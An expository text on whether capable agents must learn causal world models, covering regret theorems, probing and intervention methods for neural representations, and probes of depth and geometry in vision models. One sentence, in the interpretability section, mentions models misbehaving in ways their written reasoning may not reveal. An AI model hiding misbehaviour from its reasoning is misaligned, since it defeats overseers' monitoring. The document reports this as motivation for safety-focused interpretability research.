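An agent, in this theorem, is anything that chooses a decision in order to score well on some objective. A classifier counts, because its decision is a label. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. The agent's regret is the average score it loses by not following the best policy:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{best policy}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{agent's policy}],$$

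where $U$ is the score. If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under a large set of interventions, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of its environment. The model includes the graph and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. It covers every variable that influences the score, even those the agent can't observe. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and with zero regret the model is exact.

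The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision affects the score but not the environment. Labelling a photograph qualifies, but steering a robot does not.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred, and whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the scoring rule.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every variable, and under every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its current value, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it.
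- Each variable has finitely many values, and the list of variables includes every common cause.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the score but never its average.

The theorem also covers agents that succeed without knowing which intervention has occurred, because they would still succeed if they were given that information and ignored it.

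Low regret is a different standard from low worst-case error. In the earlier example $y = x + u + \text{noise}$, a feature $r$ copied the hidden cause $u$ in training but had a correlation of only $\rho$ with it in a new domain. The causes-only predictor had an error of 2 everywhere. The best prediction in each domain is $x + \rho r$, with an error of $2 - \rho^2$, so the causes-only predictor has a regret of $\rho^2$. The predictor $x + r$ has a regret of $(1-\rho)^2$. To have low regret in every domain, an agent must adjust its weight on $r$ as $\rho$ changes, which a fixed predictor can't do.

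### A bet on rain

A toy bet shows how decisions can reveal causal knowledge. An agent bets on whether it will rain and wins one point if it is right. Rain occurs naturally with probability $p$, which we don't know. Someone now forces rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the total chance of rain is $q + (1-q)p$. An optimal agent switches its bet from dry to rain when this total reaches 0.5. If it switches at $q = 0.2$, then

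$$0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.375.$$

We have learned $p$ from the bets alone, without watching the weather. (If the agent had already bet on rain at $q = 0$, we would have forced dry weather instead.)

The same method can test for a causal link. Suppose rain follows a low barometer reading with a probability of 0.7. Someone fixes the needle at "low" by hand, and we repeat the bets. An agent that knows the needle has no effect on the weather still switches at $q = 0.2$. An agent that relies on the correlation bets on rain from the start, and at $q = 0$ it wins 37.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, a regret of 0.25. A low-regret agent therefore can't make this mistake.

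An agent with a regret of up to $\delta$ may switch when the total chance of rain is anywhere within $\delta/2$ of 0.5. If it switches at $q = 0.2$, then $p$ is between 0.36 and 0.39 for $\delta = 0.02$, and between 0.31 and 0.44 for $\delta = 0.1$. Suppose a sea wind raises the natural chance of rain from 0.375 to 0.45. With the smaller regret, we could detect this effect from the bets. With the larger one, the ranges for $p$ with and without the wind could overlap, so we couldn't tell whether the wind matters. Similarly, the graph recovered in the theorem may omit weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

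The full proof mixes the intervention of interest with one that fixes every variable so that a different decision is clearly best. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage of the second decision over the first under the intervention of interest, and $\Delta_{\text{fixed}}$ its advantage when everything is fixed, which the scoring rule supplies. If the agent switches when the fixed case has probability $q$, then

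$$q\,\Delta_{\text{fixed}} + (1-q)\,\Delta = 0.$$

In the rain bet, $\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = 1$ and $\Delta = 2p - 1 = -0.25$. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back through their causes. To find a variable's direct causes, it fixes all the other variables and checks which of them change that variable's probabilities.

### Goals that take many steps

The first assumption excludes robots and most other systems that act over time. A follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, 2026), addresses decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that act on their environment, but it varies the agent's goals instead of the environment.

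The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state $s$, and its action $a$ leads to a next state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to a given depth, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ succeeds with a probability at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

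An outsider can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose that a robot's push opens a stiff door with unknown probability $p$. The outsider sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways:

- Press button A, then open the door on at most $k$ of 100 pushes.
- Press button B, then open the door on more than $k$ of 100 pushes.

The robot's first press shows which alternative it is pursuing, so $p$ can be estimated without watching it push the door. As $k$ rises from zero, an optimal robot switches from B to A when "at most $k$" becomes the more likely outcome. If it switches at $k = 30$, the estimate of $p$ is $(30 - 0.5)/100 = 0.295$.

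With more pushes, the robot's choice depends on smaller differences in $p$. For goals up to depth $n$, the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, this gives:

| Goal depth | Largest error, failure rate 10% | Largest error, failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
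| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if the bound holds for very deep goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 1,001 and a 10% failure rate is about 0.0015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the event can happen.

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If button A opens a door 90% of the time and button B 20%, the agent should press A, and it should also press A if the figures are 51% and 50%. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. The rain bet is also a one-step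 decision, but there we can force rain with a known probability and compare $p$ with it.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the procedure worked even where the theorem gave no guarantee. But these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract an existing model, but it doesn't show that an agent built without one will acquire it.

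The recovered probabilities describe what the agent's actions do, which is a limited kind of causal knowledge. If two parts of the state change together, the transition probabilities generally don't show which affects the other. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this as long as no one interferes with just one part. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that completes long tasks may therefore fail when its environment changes.

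Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, adds that even knowing exactly how likely each outcome is under each action isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. If the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a drug, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering.

### Support for both sides

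Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a justification for causal representation learning, because any method that achieves strong robustness must learn a causal model. But the proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture, so a large network trained by empirical risk minimisation that met the regret bound would also have learned a causal model, without a built-in graph or an invariance penalty. The theorem therefore supports the goal of causal representation learning more than its methods.

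Richens and Everitt's result doesn't show that scale will make an agent robust, because it assumes the agent is already robust. They point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. For example, the sunny city's sales records don't show whether shorts raise sales, so no method trained on them alone can guarantee low regret when someone hands out shorts. Whether an explicit method is necessary therefore depends on what the data contain and what the method adds to them.

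*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph. When the models could observe everything, both predicted equally well under shifted conditions. When they could observe only part of the environment, the correct graph limited the spread of errors. These results are what one would expect if explicit causal knowledge helps mainly by supplying information missing from the data.

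### How demanding the conditions are

The theorem's most demanding condition is the set of interventions the agent must handle. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To meet the condition, a medical AI would have to make near-optimal decisions after every possible change to every relevant disease and symptom, a far wider range of shifts than CLIP is robust to.

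An agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under some intervention, but that intervention may never occur in practice. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they don't establish how much.

Image recognition tasks can fail to meet the requirement that no single policy is always best. If the animal is clearly visible in every photograph, the rule "name the animal" is best on grass, sand and snow. A classifier that follows this rule needs no knowledge of why cows stand on grass. Robustness to new backgrounds, which many image benchmarks measure, therefore doesn't require a causal model of the scene.

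Real systems are also unlikely to meet a bound that applies to every goal. Nayebi replaces it with a bound on the average failure rate $\bar\delta$ over the test goals, and allows agents that choose partly at random. One version of the result limits the average error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of attempts. With an average failure rate of 4%, the second term is 0.06 however large $n$ is, and no version of the bound reduces it below 0.04. Deeper goals can't remove this uncertainty, because an agent with a good average may still fail completely on a few goals.

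In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) keeps the bound on every goal but allows random choices, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

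The two papers seem to disagree about agents that can't see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the hidden transition probabilities can still be recovered, while Nayebi argues that low regret isn't generally enough to recover them. They differ because they define goals differently. Cifuentes defines goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. In an extreme case where all states look the same, the best agent can make its first choice and then move at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, that a penalty for taking time might make the result false, and that defining goals by observations would remove the need for a model in the extreme case.

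Nayebi defines tests by what the agent observes, so the agent doesn't have to distinguish hidden worlds that produce the same observations. This version seems closer to how developers evaluate real systems. For example, a model scored only on its sales predictions has to track the weather only as far as the weather changes those predictions.

### Knowledge without a separate component

An outsider may be able to recover a causal model from an agent's behaviour even if the model isn't a separate part of the agent. An agent that looked up the best bet for every value of $q$ in a table would win as often as one that understood the weather. Anyone could calculate $p = 0.375$ from the row where the bet changes, but no entry in the table contains that number. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses the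 model to plan.

Such a table would be impractical in a complicated environment. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to fix some of them and leave the rest alone. A network with far fewer parameters would have to compress the table, and a causal model is an efficient way to do so. But neither theorem shows that a causal model is the only way, or that the network would store each variable separately.

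Nayebi comes closer to describing the agent's internals. If two histories require clearly different predictions on the tests, an agent with low enough regret must be in different memory states after them. But that difference could be spread across thousands of activations in a form that no simple probe can read.

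## How to test whether a network encodes a causal variable

To find out what a network represents, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that tries to read a given quantity from the internal activations of a frozen network. They often describe a successful probe as proof that the network "encodes" the quantity. But success with a probe is only the weakest of four findings, listed here from weakest to strongest:

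| Finding | Main test |
|---|---|
| The variable can be read from the activations | Train a probe |
| It can be read better than its correlates would allow | Compare baselines, then break the correlation |
| The network uses it | Edit the activations |
| Changing it alters other variables and the output as the true causal relations require | Swap activations between inputs and compare the result with a causal model |

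### Reading a variable from activations

Take depth, the distance from the camera to the object shown. Researchers run the frozen network on pictures with known depths and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then fit a probe on some of the pictures and score it on the rest. A linear probe predicts depth as a weighted sum, $\hat d = w^\top h + b$, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

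$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(d - \hat d)^2]}{\text{Var}(d)}.$$

A linear probe suits the identifiability theorems, most of which guarantee recovery up to a linear map. A nonlinear probe can find variables that are not linearly encoded, but it may also compute a variable that the network has not computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything about the input.

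They measured this problem on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps it wherever it appears. Because these labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

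| Activations and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost anything. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

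The untrained network had random weights and took ELMo's basic word vectors as input. A probe on ELMo's second layer was barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but it was more selective. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and it is easy to read from the untrained network but harder to read from the second layer. Since the second-layer probe did just as well, it was probably using something ELMo had learned.

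A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that success on random labels can only be due to the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection, since the same linear probe scored anywhere from 65.2% to 75.7% on random labels depending on the activations. High selectivity also doesn't rule out that the probe is using a real correlate of the property. For example, a probe that infers depth from an object's position in the picture isn't memorising anything, so it can be highly selective without reading depth.

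### An invented example with depth

Suppose linear probes explain the following shares of the variance in depth (the numbers are invented):

- Position in the picture alone explains 60%, because things near the bottom edge are usually closer.
- An untrained encoder with the same architecture explains 65%.
- The trained encoder explains 80%.

The untrained encoder is the right baseline for the effect of training, because even random weights preserve some information about position and brightness. The trained encoder explains 15 percentage points more of the variance, which is 43% of what the untrained encoder left unexplained. If this gap is larger than the variation between random initialisations, training made information related to depth easier to read.

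This result doesn't show that the encoder represents depth. People photograph cups from close up and cows from far away, so object category also predicts depth. If category is independent of position and explains another 20% of the variance, an encoder that represents only position and category will reach 80% without estimating depth. The 15 points also don't show that the network uses the information.

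Subtracting a baseline score can also understate what the encoder has learned. If an encoder infers depth from perspective, the subtraction still removes the part of depth that position also predicts. The tiny gap between ELMo's second layer and the untrained network is a reason not to treat such differences as measures of how much a network has learned.

The remedy is to break the correlation, for example by rendering scenes in which objects appear at any height in the picture, whatever their distance. Researchers can then apply the old probe unchanged, or fit a new one. Two encoders that both scored 80% on ordinary pictures now give very different results:

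| The encoder represents | Old probe, position uninformative | New probe, position uninformative | New probe, position and category uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and category only | −40% | 20% | 0% |
| A noisy estimate of distance | 80% | 80% | 80% |

This assumes the spread of depths and the noise stay the same. The negative score means the old probe does worse than guessing the average depth every time. With the variance of depth set to 1, the probe's squared error is $1 + 0.6 + 0.2 - 2(0.2) = 1.4$, because it still adds a contribution from position that is no longer related to depth.

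An encoder might encode distance as well as position. The old probe could then fail because it relied on position, just as a classifier's final layer can rely on the background even when features for the bird are available. This makes the new probe the better test of what the encoder contains. But researchers can only break the correlations they have thought of, and rendered scenes may look so unlike the training data that the encoder fails for other reasons.

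### Editing the activations

A probe can decode a variable perfectly from hidden units that have no effect on a network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its three hidden units hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, but the output depends only on the second. A probe can decode $x+y$ from the first unit without error, yet changing that unit never changes the output.

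The obvious test of use is to delete the variable and see whether performance suffers. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, researchers replace the activations with

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

and run the rest of the network. Many have taken a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the variable readable. Suppose the activations store a variable twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. If the network reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still there, and if it reads the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though it depends completely on $y$.

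Jiang studied small networks trained on formal tasks. On a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting one direction reduced a network's accuracy by nearly a third, but a newly fitted probe could still recover the nesting depth as well as before. Across all tasks, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

A better procedure, which earlier researchers developed, is to fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions harms a network regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. Removing the variable this way reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random directions. In one pretrained model that tracked whether a string had an odd or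 even number of ones, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, while deleting the whole set eliminated almost all of it.

These tasks are easier to test than depth in an image classifier, because the deleted variable was also the answer the network had to give. On ordinary pictures from the invented example, removing every linear trace of depth must also damage the representation of position, because position predicts 60% of the variance in depth. If the classifier then does worse, it may have needed position rather than depth. This test therefore also requires pictures in which depth and position are uncorrelated. Jiang also does not establish how to remove a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

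Researchers can also add a direction instead of deleting one, which is called steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses directions that make a chatbot refuse requests. Researchers can use such a direction to control refusals, but it may mix several concepts or push the network into states it would never reach on its own.

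### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention avoids some of these problems by using values that the network itself produced. It tests whether part of a network plays the same role as a variable in a specified causal model. For the adding network, the hypothesis might be that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$. Geiger and colleagues test this in four steps:

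1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. In the causal model, give $S$ its value from the source, which is 9, and keep $z = 3$ from the base. The output should be 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the place thought to hold $S$. Run it on the base and overwrite that place with the recorded values.
4. Check whether the network outputs 12, then repeat for other pairs.

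The network described above fails this test at every location. Swapping its first unit leaves the output at 6 because the rest of the network doesn't use that unit. Swapping the middle unit gives 15 because that unit also carries $z$. If some location passed for every pair, and the matching test for $z$ also succeeded, the causal model would be an abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

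Real networks pass this test on only some swaps, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree. This score also needs a baseline, because if 60% of the swaps shouldn't change the answer, a location that has no effect on the network's output still scores 60%. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked especially closely at swaps that should change the answer.

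One test of the method used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The causal model was the known procedure that had generated the correct answers by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at almost every location tested, and scoring them by selectivity instead of accuracy made little difference. Swapping activations between inputs had the predicted effect at only a few locations. Still, for almost every variable in the causal model, BERT behaved as the model required on a substantial subset of examples. A simpler network showed much less of this structure.

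The result shows that a standard network can learn such variables, but it is weak evidence that prediction alone produces them, because the training data included separate labelled examples of the phrase relations. Without these examples, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

A variable may also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to this case by learning a rotation of the activations and swapping coordinates in the rotated space. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies it to the language model Alpaca. Learning the rotation makes false positives more likely, because it searches for whatever swap produces the right outputs. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such a swap succeeded through a normally dormant pathway.

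Swapping activations can wrongly suggest that a network uses a variable. Suppose one unit records depth (0 for near, 1 for far) but doesn't affect the output, and a second unit is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Swapping the component along the diagonal between them from a far picture into a near one changes the near picture's values from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output now responds to depth, although the network never used either unit for that purpose. Testing on new pairs of pictures won't expose the problem, because the same swap works there too, but checking whether the second unit ever varies without intervention would. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test, so researchers have to choose them and defend the choice.

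A network can also pass every interchange intervention test for a causal model that is wrong about the world. For example, a network trained on the ice cream records might use shorts to predict a higher chance of a purchase. These tests would show that the network uses a variable for shorts, but not that wearing shorts makes people buy ice cream. The strongest of the four findings therefore requires a causal model whose relations hold in the world.

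For depth, we can use geometry to predict what an edit to a network's internal representation should change. How tall an object looks depends on its real height and its distance. If we change an image generator's representation of a cow's distance from 10 to 20 metres, the cow in the picture should become half as tall and keep its colour. In a network that interprets a fixed photograph, the same edit should double the estimate of the cow's real height. Researchers have tried similar edits to representations of depth in image models and of board positions in models trained on games.

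### Claims that go beyond the test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues checked how well the wording of interpretability research matches its evidence. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. For example, some papers made causal-sounding claims based on probes alone, and others found one circuit that affected a behaviour and called it "the" circuit, although other circuits might produce the same behaviour. The findings themselves may still be right, because the annotators judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues blame immature terminology rather than unreliable results.

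They also say that claims about what a network would have done on one particular input mostly can't be verified without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when the edit is precisely specified. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a neural network is a closed system that researchers can observe and manipulate completely, so they can rerun the same input with the edit and see what the network does. The difficulty is knowing that the edit changed only depth.

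### Scores that reward the wrong representation

Researchers who design methods for causal representation learning usually test them on data generated from known variables, then calculate a score for how well each method recovered those variables. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on artificial encoders whose correct scores they knew in advance. Every score they examined failed in at least one common situation.

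The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each true variable with one learned coordinate and averages the strengths of the correlations. It is meant to be high only when each coordinate tracks a single variable. Suppose instead that the coordinates are mixtures of animal and background, $3z_1 + 2z_2$ and $2z_1 + 3z_2$. If the variables have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the score is

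$$\text{MCC} = \frac{3 + 2\rho}{\sqrt{13 + 12\rho}}.$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of the same encoder rises from 0.83 when the variables are independent to 0.98 when their correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues measured scores of up to 0.97 for encoders that mix the variables. This is a serious flaw for causal research, where the variables are correlated by design. MCC also gives a perfect score to an encoder that keeps one variable perfectly and discards the rest, because it counts only matched pairs.

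Even random numbers can score well, because when there are many coordinates, some will correlate with the true variables by chance. In one paper's test, pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. That figure presumably comes from a very small sample. According to the paper's formula, the score for noise grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples. Ignoring constants, this is only about 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, which is the same ratio. The paper sensibly recommends reporting the score of a random encoder alongside that of the encoder being tested.

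The share of variance explained, $R^2$, was the most robust of the common scores and stayed near zero for noise. But it can't distinguish separate variables from linear mixtures of them, and it is above zero for a variable that the encoder discarded if a correlated one remains. For example, position alone scored 60% for depth.

### Testing a variable without explaining the whole network

Interchange interventions test one hypothesis at a time, and fully explaining a large network would take a great many. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for such an explanation, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing need to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning may not reveal. Google DeepMind's team described a similar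 move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, finding candidate variables will become much easier. Researchers would still need to test whether the network uses a neuron whose meaning they recognise, because the unit that held $x + y$ in the adding network was understandable but had no effect on the output.

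## Depth and geometry in vision models

Photographs suit these tests well because their causal model is known from physics. The scene's shape, materials and lighting, and the camera's position, determine every pixel. Sensors can measure depth in real rooms, so researchers can compare a network's activations with the true values of at least one cause, which they can't do for most natural data.

### How a scene causes its picture

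Suppose a point on a matte surface lies at $(X, Y, Z)$ relative to the camera, so that $Z$ is its depth. Its horizontal position $x$ in the picture and its brightness $I$ are approximately

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad I = \rho\, v\, \max(0,\; n \cdot \ell).$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length, $\rho$ is the share of light the material reflects, $n$ is the surface normal (the direction the surface faces), and $\ell$ is the direction and strength of the light. The factor $v$ is 0 if the point is in shadow and 1 otherwise. If another surface lies in front of the point (occludes it), the point doesn't appear in the image.

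These are structural equations, so an intervention on any variable on the right has a definite effect. White paper that reflects 80% of the light and faces 60 degrees away from a lamp of strength 1 has a brightness of 0.4. So does a grey card that reflects 40% and faces the lamp directly. If someone moves the lamp directly in front of the paper, the paper's brightness rises to 0.8 and the card's falls to 0.2. A network could predict these changes if it represented material and orientation separately, but not if it recorded only brightness.

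Some of these variables have causes of their own. Shape and camera position together determine depth and occlusion, and shape and light determine shadows. Moving the camera therefore changes the depth of every point but not the shape of the scene. A network could represent depth accurately in each picture without representing the shape that stays the same across pictures.

Different scenes can produce the same picture. If everything in a scene were twice as large and twice as far away, the picture would be the same. Any estimate of depth from a single picture therefore has to rely partly on correlates, such as the usual size of a cow or an object's position in the frame.

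### Reading depth from one picture

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, looked for depth and surface normals in 26 frozen networks. They saw no reason to expect the networks to encode geometry linearly, so they used a nonlinear probe, a small convolutional network that took activations from several layers and predicted a value for every pixel. They used two datasets, one of indoor rooms and one of single objects in many poses.

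The depth columns below give the share of pixels where the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The last two columns come from a test in which the camera's position relative to the object changes.

| Network | Trained to | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Points matched, view change under 30° | Points matched, 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match views of a picture, without labels | 93.4% | 68.8% | 90.6% | 32.0% |
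| DeiT III | Classify ImageNet pictures | 86.9% | 59.7% | 91.5% | 22.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generate pictures from text | 82.6% | 51.9% | 91.2% | 11.1% |
| MiDaS | Estimate depth | 78.7% | 58.5% | 82.2% | 22.9% |
| SAM | Outline objects | 75.6% | 49.3% | 88.6% | 12.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 67.9% | 36.3% | 76.9% | 11.1% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 52.1% | 25.0% | 42.3% | 10.7% |

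DINOv2's depth maps were detailed enough to show a cow's ear. CLIP's were blurry and seemed to follow rules such as "floor pixels are close", so position in the picture probably accounts for much of its 52.1% score. CLIP did much worse on objects in varied poses, where fewer such rules apply, although the two columns aren't strictly comparable because the object depths were on a relative scale. The models ranked similarly on surface normals. In rooms, the probe's estimate was within 11.25 degrees of the true direction for 62% of pixels with DINOv2 and 29% with CLIP.

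DINOv2, trained without depth labels, beat MiDaS, a larger network trained with them. This supports the case for scale, though DINOv2's developers had used several benchmark datasets, including these rooms, to select its training images. Increasing network size alone helped little, with a larger DINOv2 scoring 94.8% and a larger CLIP scoring 51.7%. Training iBOT, a forerunner of DINOv2, on more varied images raised its score from 85.1% to 91.1% in a large network but only from 83.9% to 85.0% in a smaller one.

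### Moving the camera

For the matching test, El Banani and colleagues compared two photographs of the same object in different surroundings. For each point in one photograph, they found the point in the other with the most similar activations, and kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches. They then counted how many of these matches fell on nearly the same spot on the object. The test trains no probe, so the result depends only on the model's own activations.

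Every network did far worse at large changes of view than at small ones, and Stable Diffusion went from one of the best to one of the worst. After a large change of view, it still matched chair legs with chair legs, but often the wrong ones, apparently pairing a leg on the right of one picture with whichever leg was on the right of the other. These mistakes suggest that it did worse because its activations record what a part is and where it appears in the picture, instead of where it is on the chair. El Banani and colleagues call such representations "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

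Even a network that represented depth and surface orientation perfectly relative to the camera would lose matches on this test, because moving the camera changes both. The low scores show that the representation changes with the view, but the object's shape might still be recoverable from several views together.

In *Feat2GS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used two to seven photographs of each scene to train a small two-layer network for that scene. The network turned a frozen model's activations into 3D Gaussians, which are coloured blobs with a position, size and opacity. They then rendered the blobs from new camera positions and compared the results with real photographs. One dataset also included dense clouds of measured points, which let them measure the 3D error directly.

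Averaged over that dataset, the reconstructed points were 5.4 units from the truth for the best of ten frozen networks and 11.6 for the worst, Stable Diffusion. A baseline that used only pixel coordinates and colours was off by 46.7. Several views together therefore reveal much more shape than nearest-neighbour matching suggests. But the small network learned each scene separately, starting from positions estimated by DUSt3R, a model trained on 3D data. The activations only had to be similar for the same point in different photographs and different for different points, which doesn't require them to contain the scene's shape.

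The comparison between DUSt3R and MiDaS fits the distinction between depth and shape. They have the same type of encoder and similar amounts of training data, but MiDaS was trained to predict depth, which changes when the camera moves, while DUSt3R was trained to predict each point's position in a coordinate system shared by two views. DUSt3R had the lower error, 7.0 compared with 8.2 for MiDaS.

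Chen and colleagues also tested whether the activations preserve colour and texture. All the networks did poorly, often worse than the simple baseline. A likely reason is that many training methods randomly change a picture's colours and train the network to ignore the change. MAE, whose training only crops pictures, kept sharper textures. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues would predict this, since the alterations determine which variables survive. Material and light are causes of a picture, as shape is, so training with such alterations recovers some of the causes and discards others.

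### Shadow, support, material and occlusion

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to test a wider set of properties. They marked two regions in a real photograph, averaged the activations over each, and trained a linear classifier on the difference to predict, for example, whether one object supports the other or whether a shadow belongs to a given object. The scores below are the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50%.

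| Question about two regions | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one farther away? | 99.2% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 99.6% |
| Is this the object's shadow? | 94.9% | 95.8% | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| Are they on the same plane? | 92.3% | 94.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Does one support the other? | 90.6% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 71.8% | 82.1% | 62.0% | 86.0% |
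| Are they parts of one object, split by something in front? | 81.2% | 84.4% | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| Are they the same material? | 78.7% | 83.5% | 65.5% | 83.6% |

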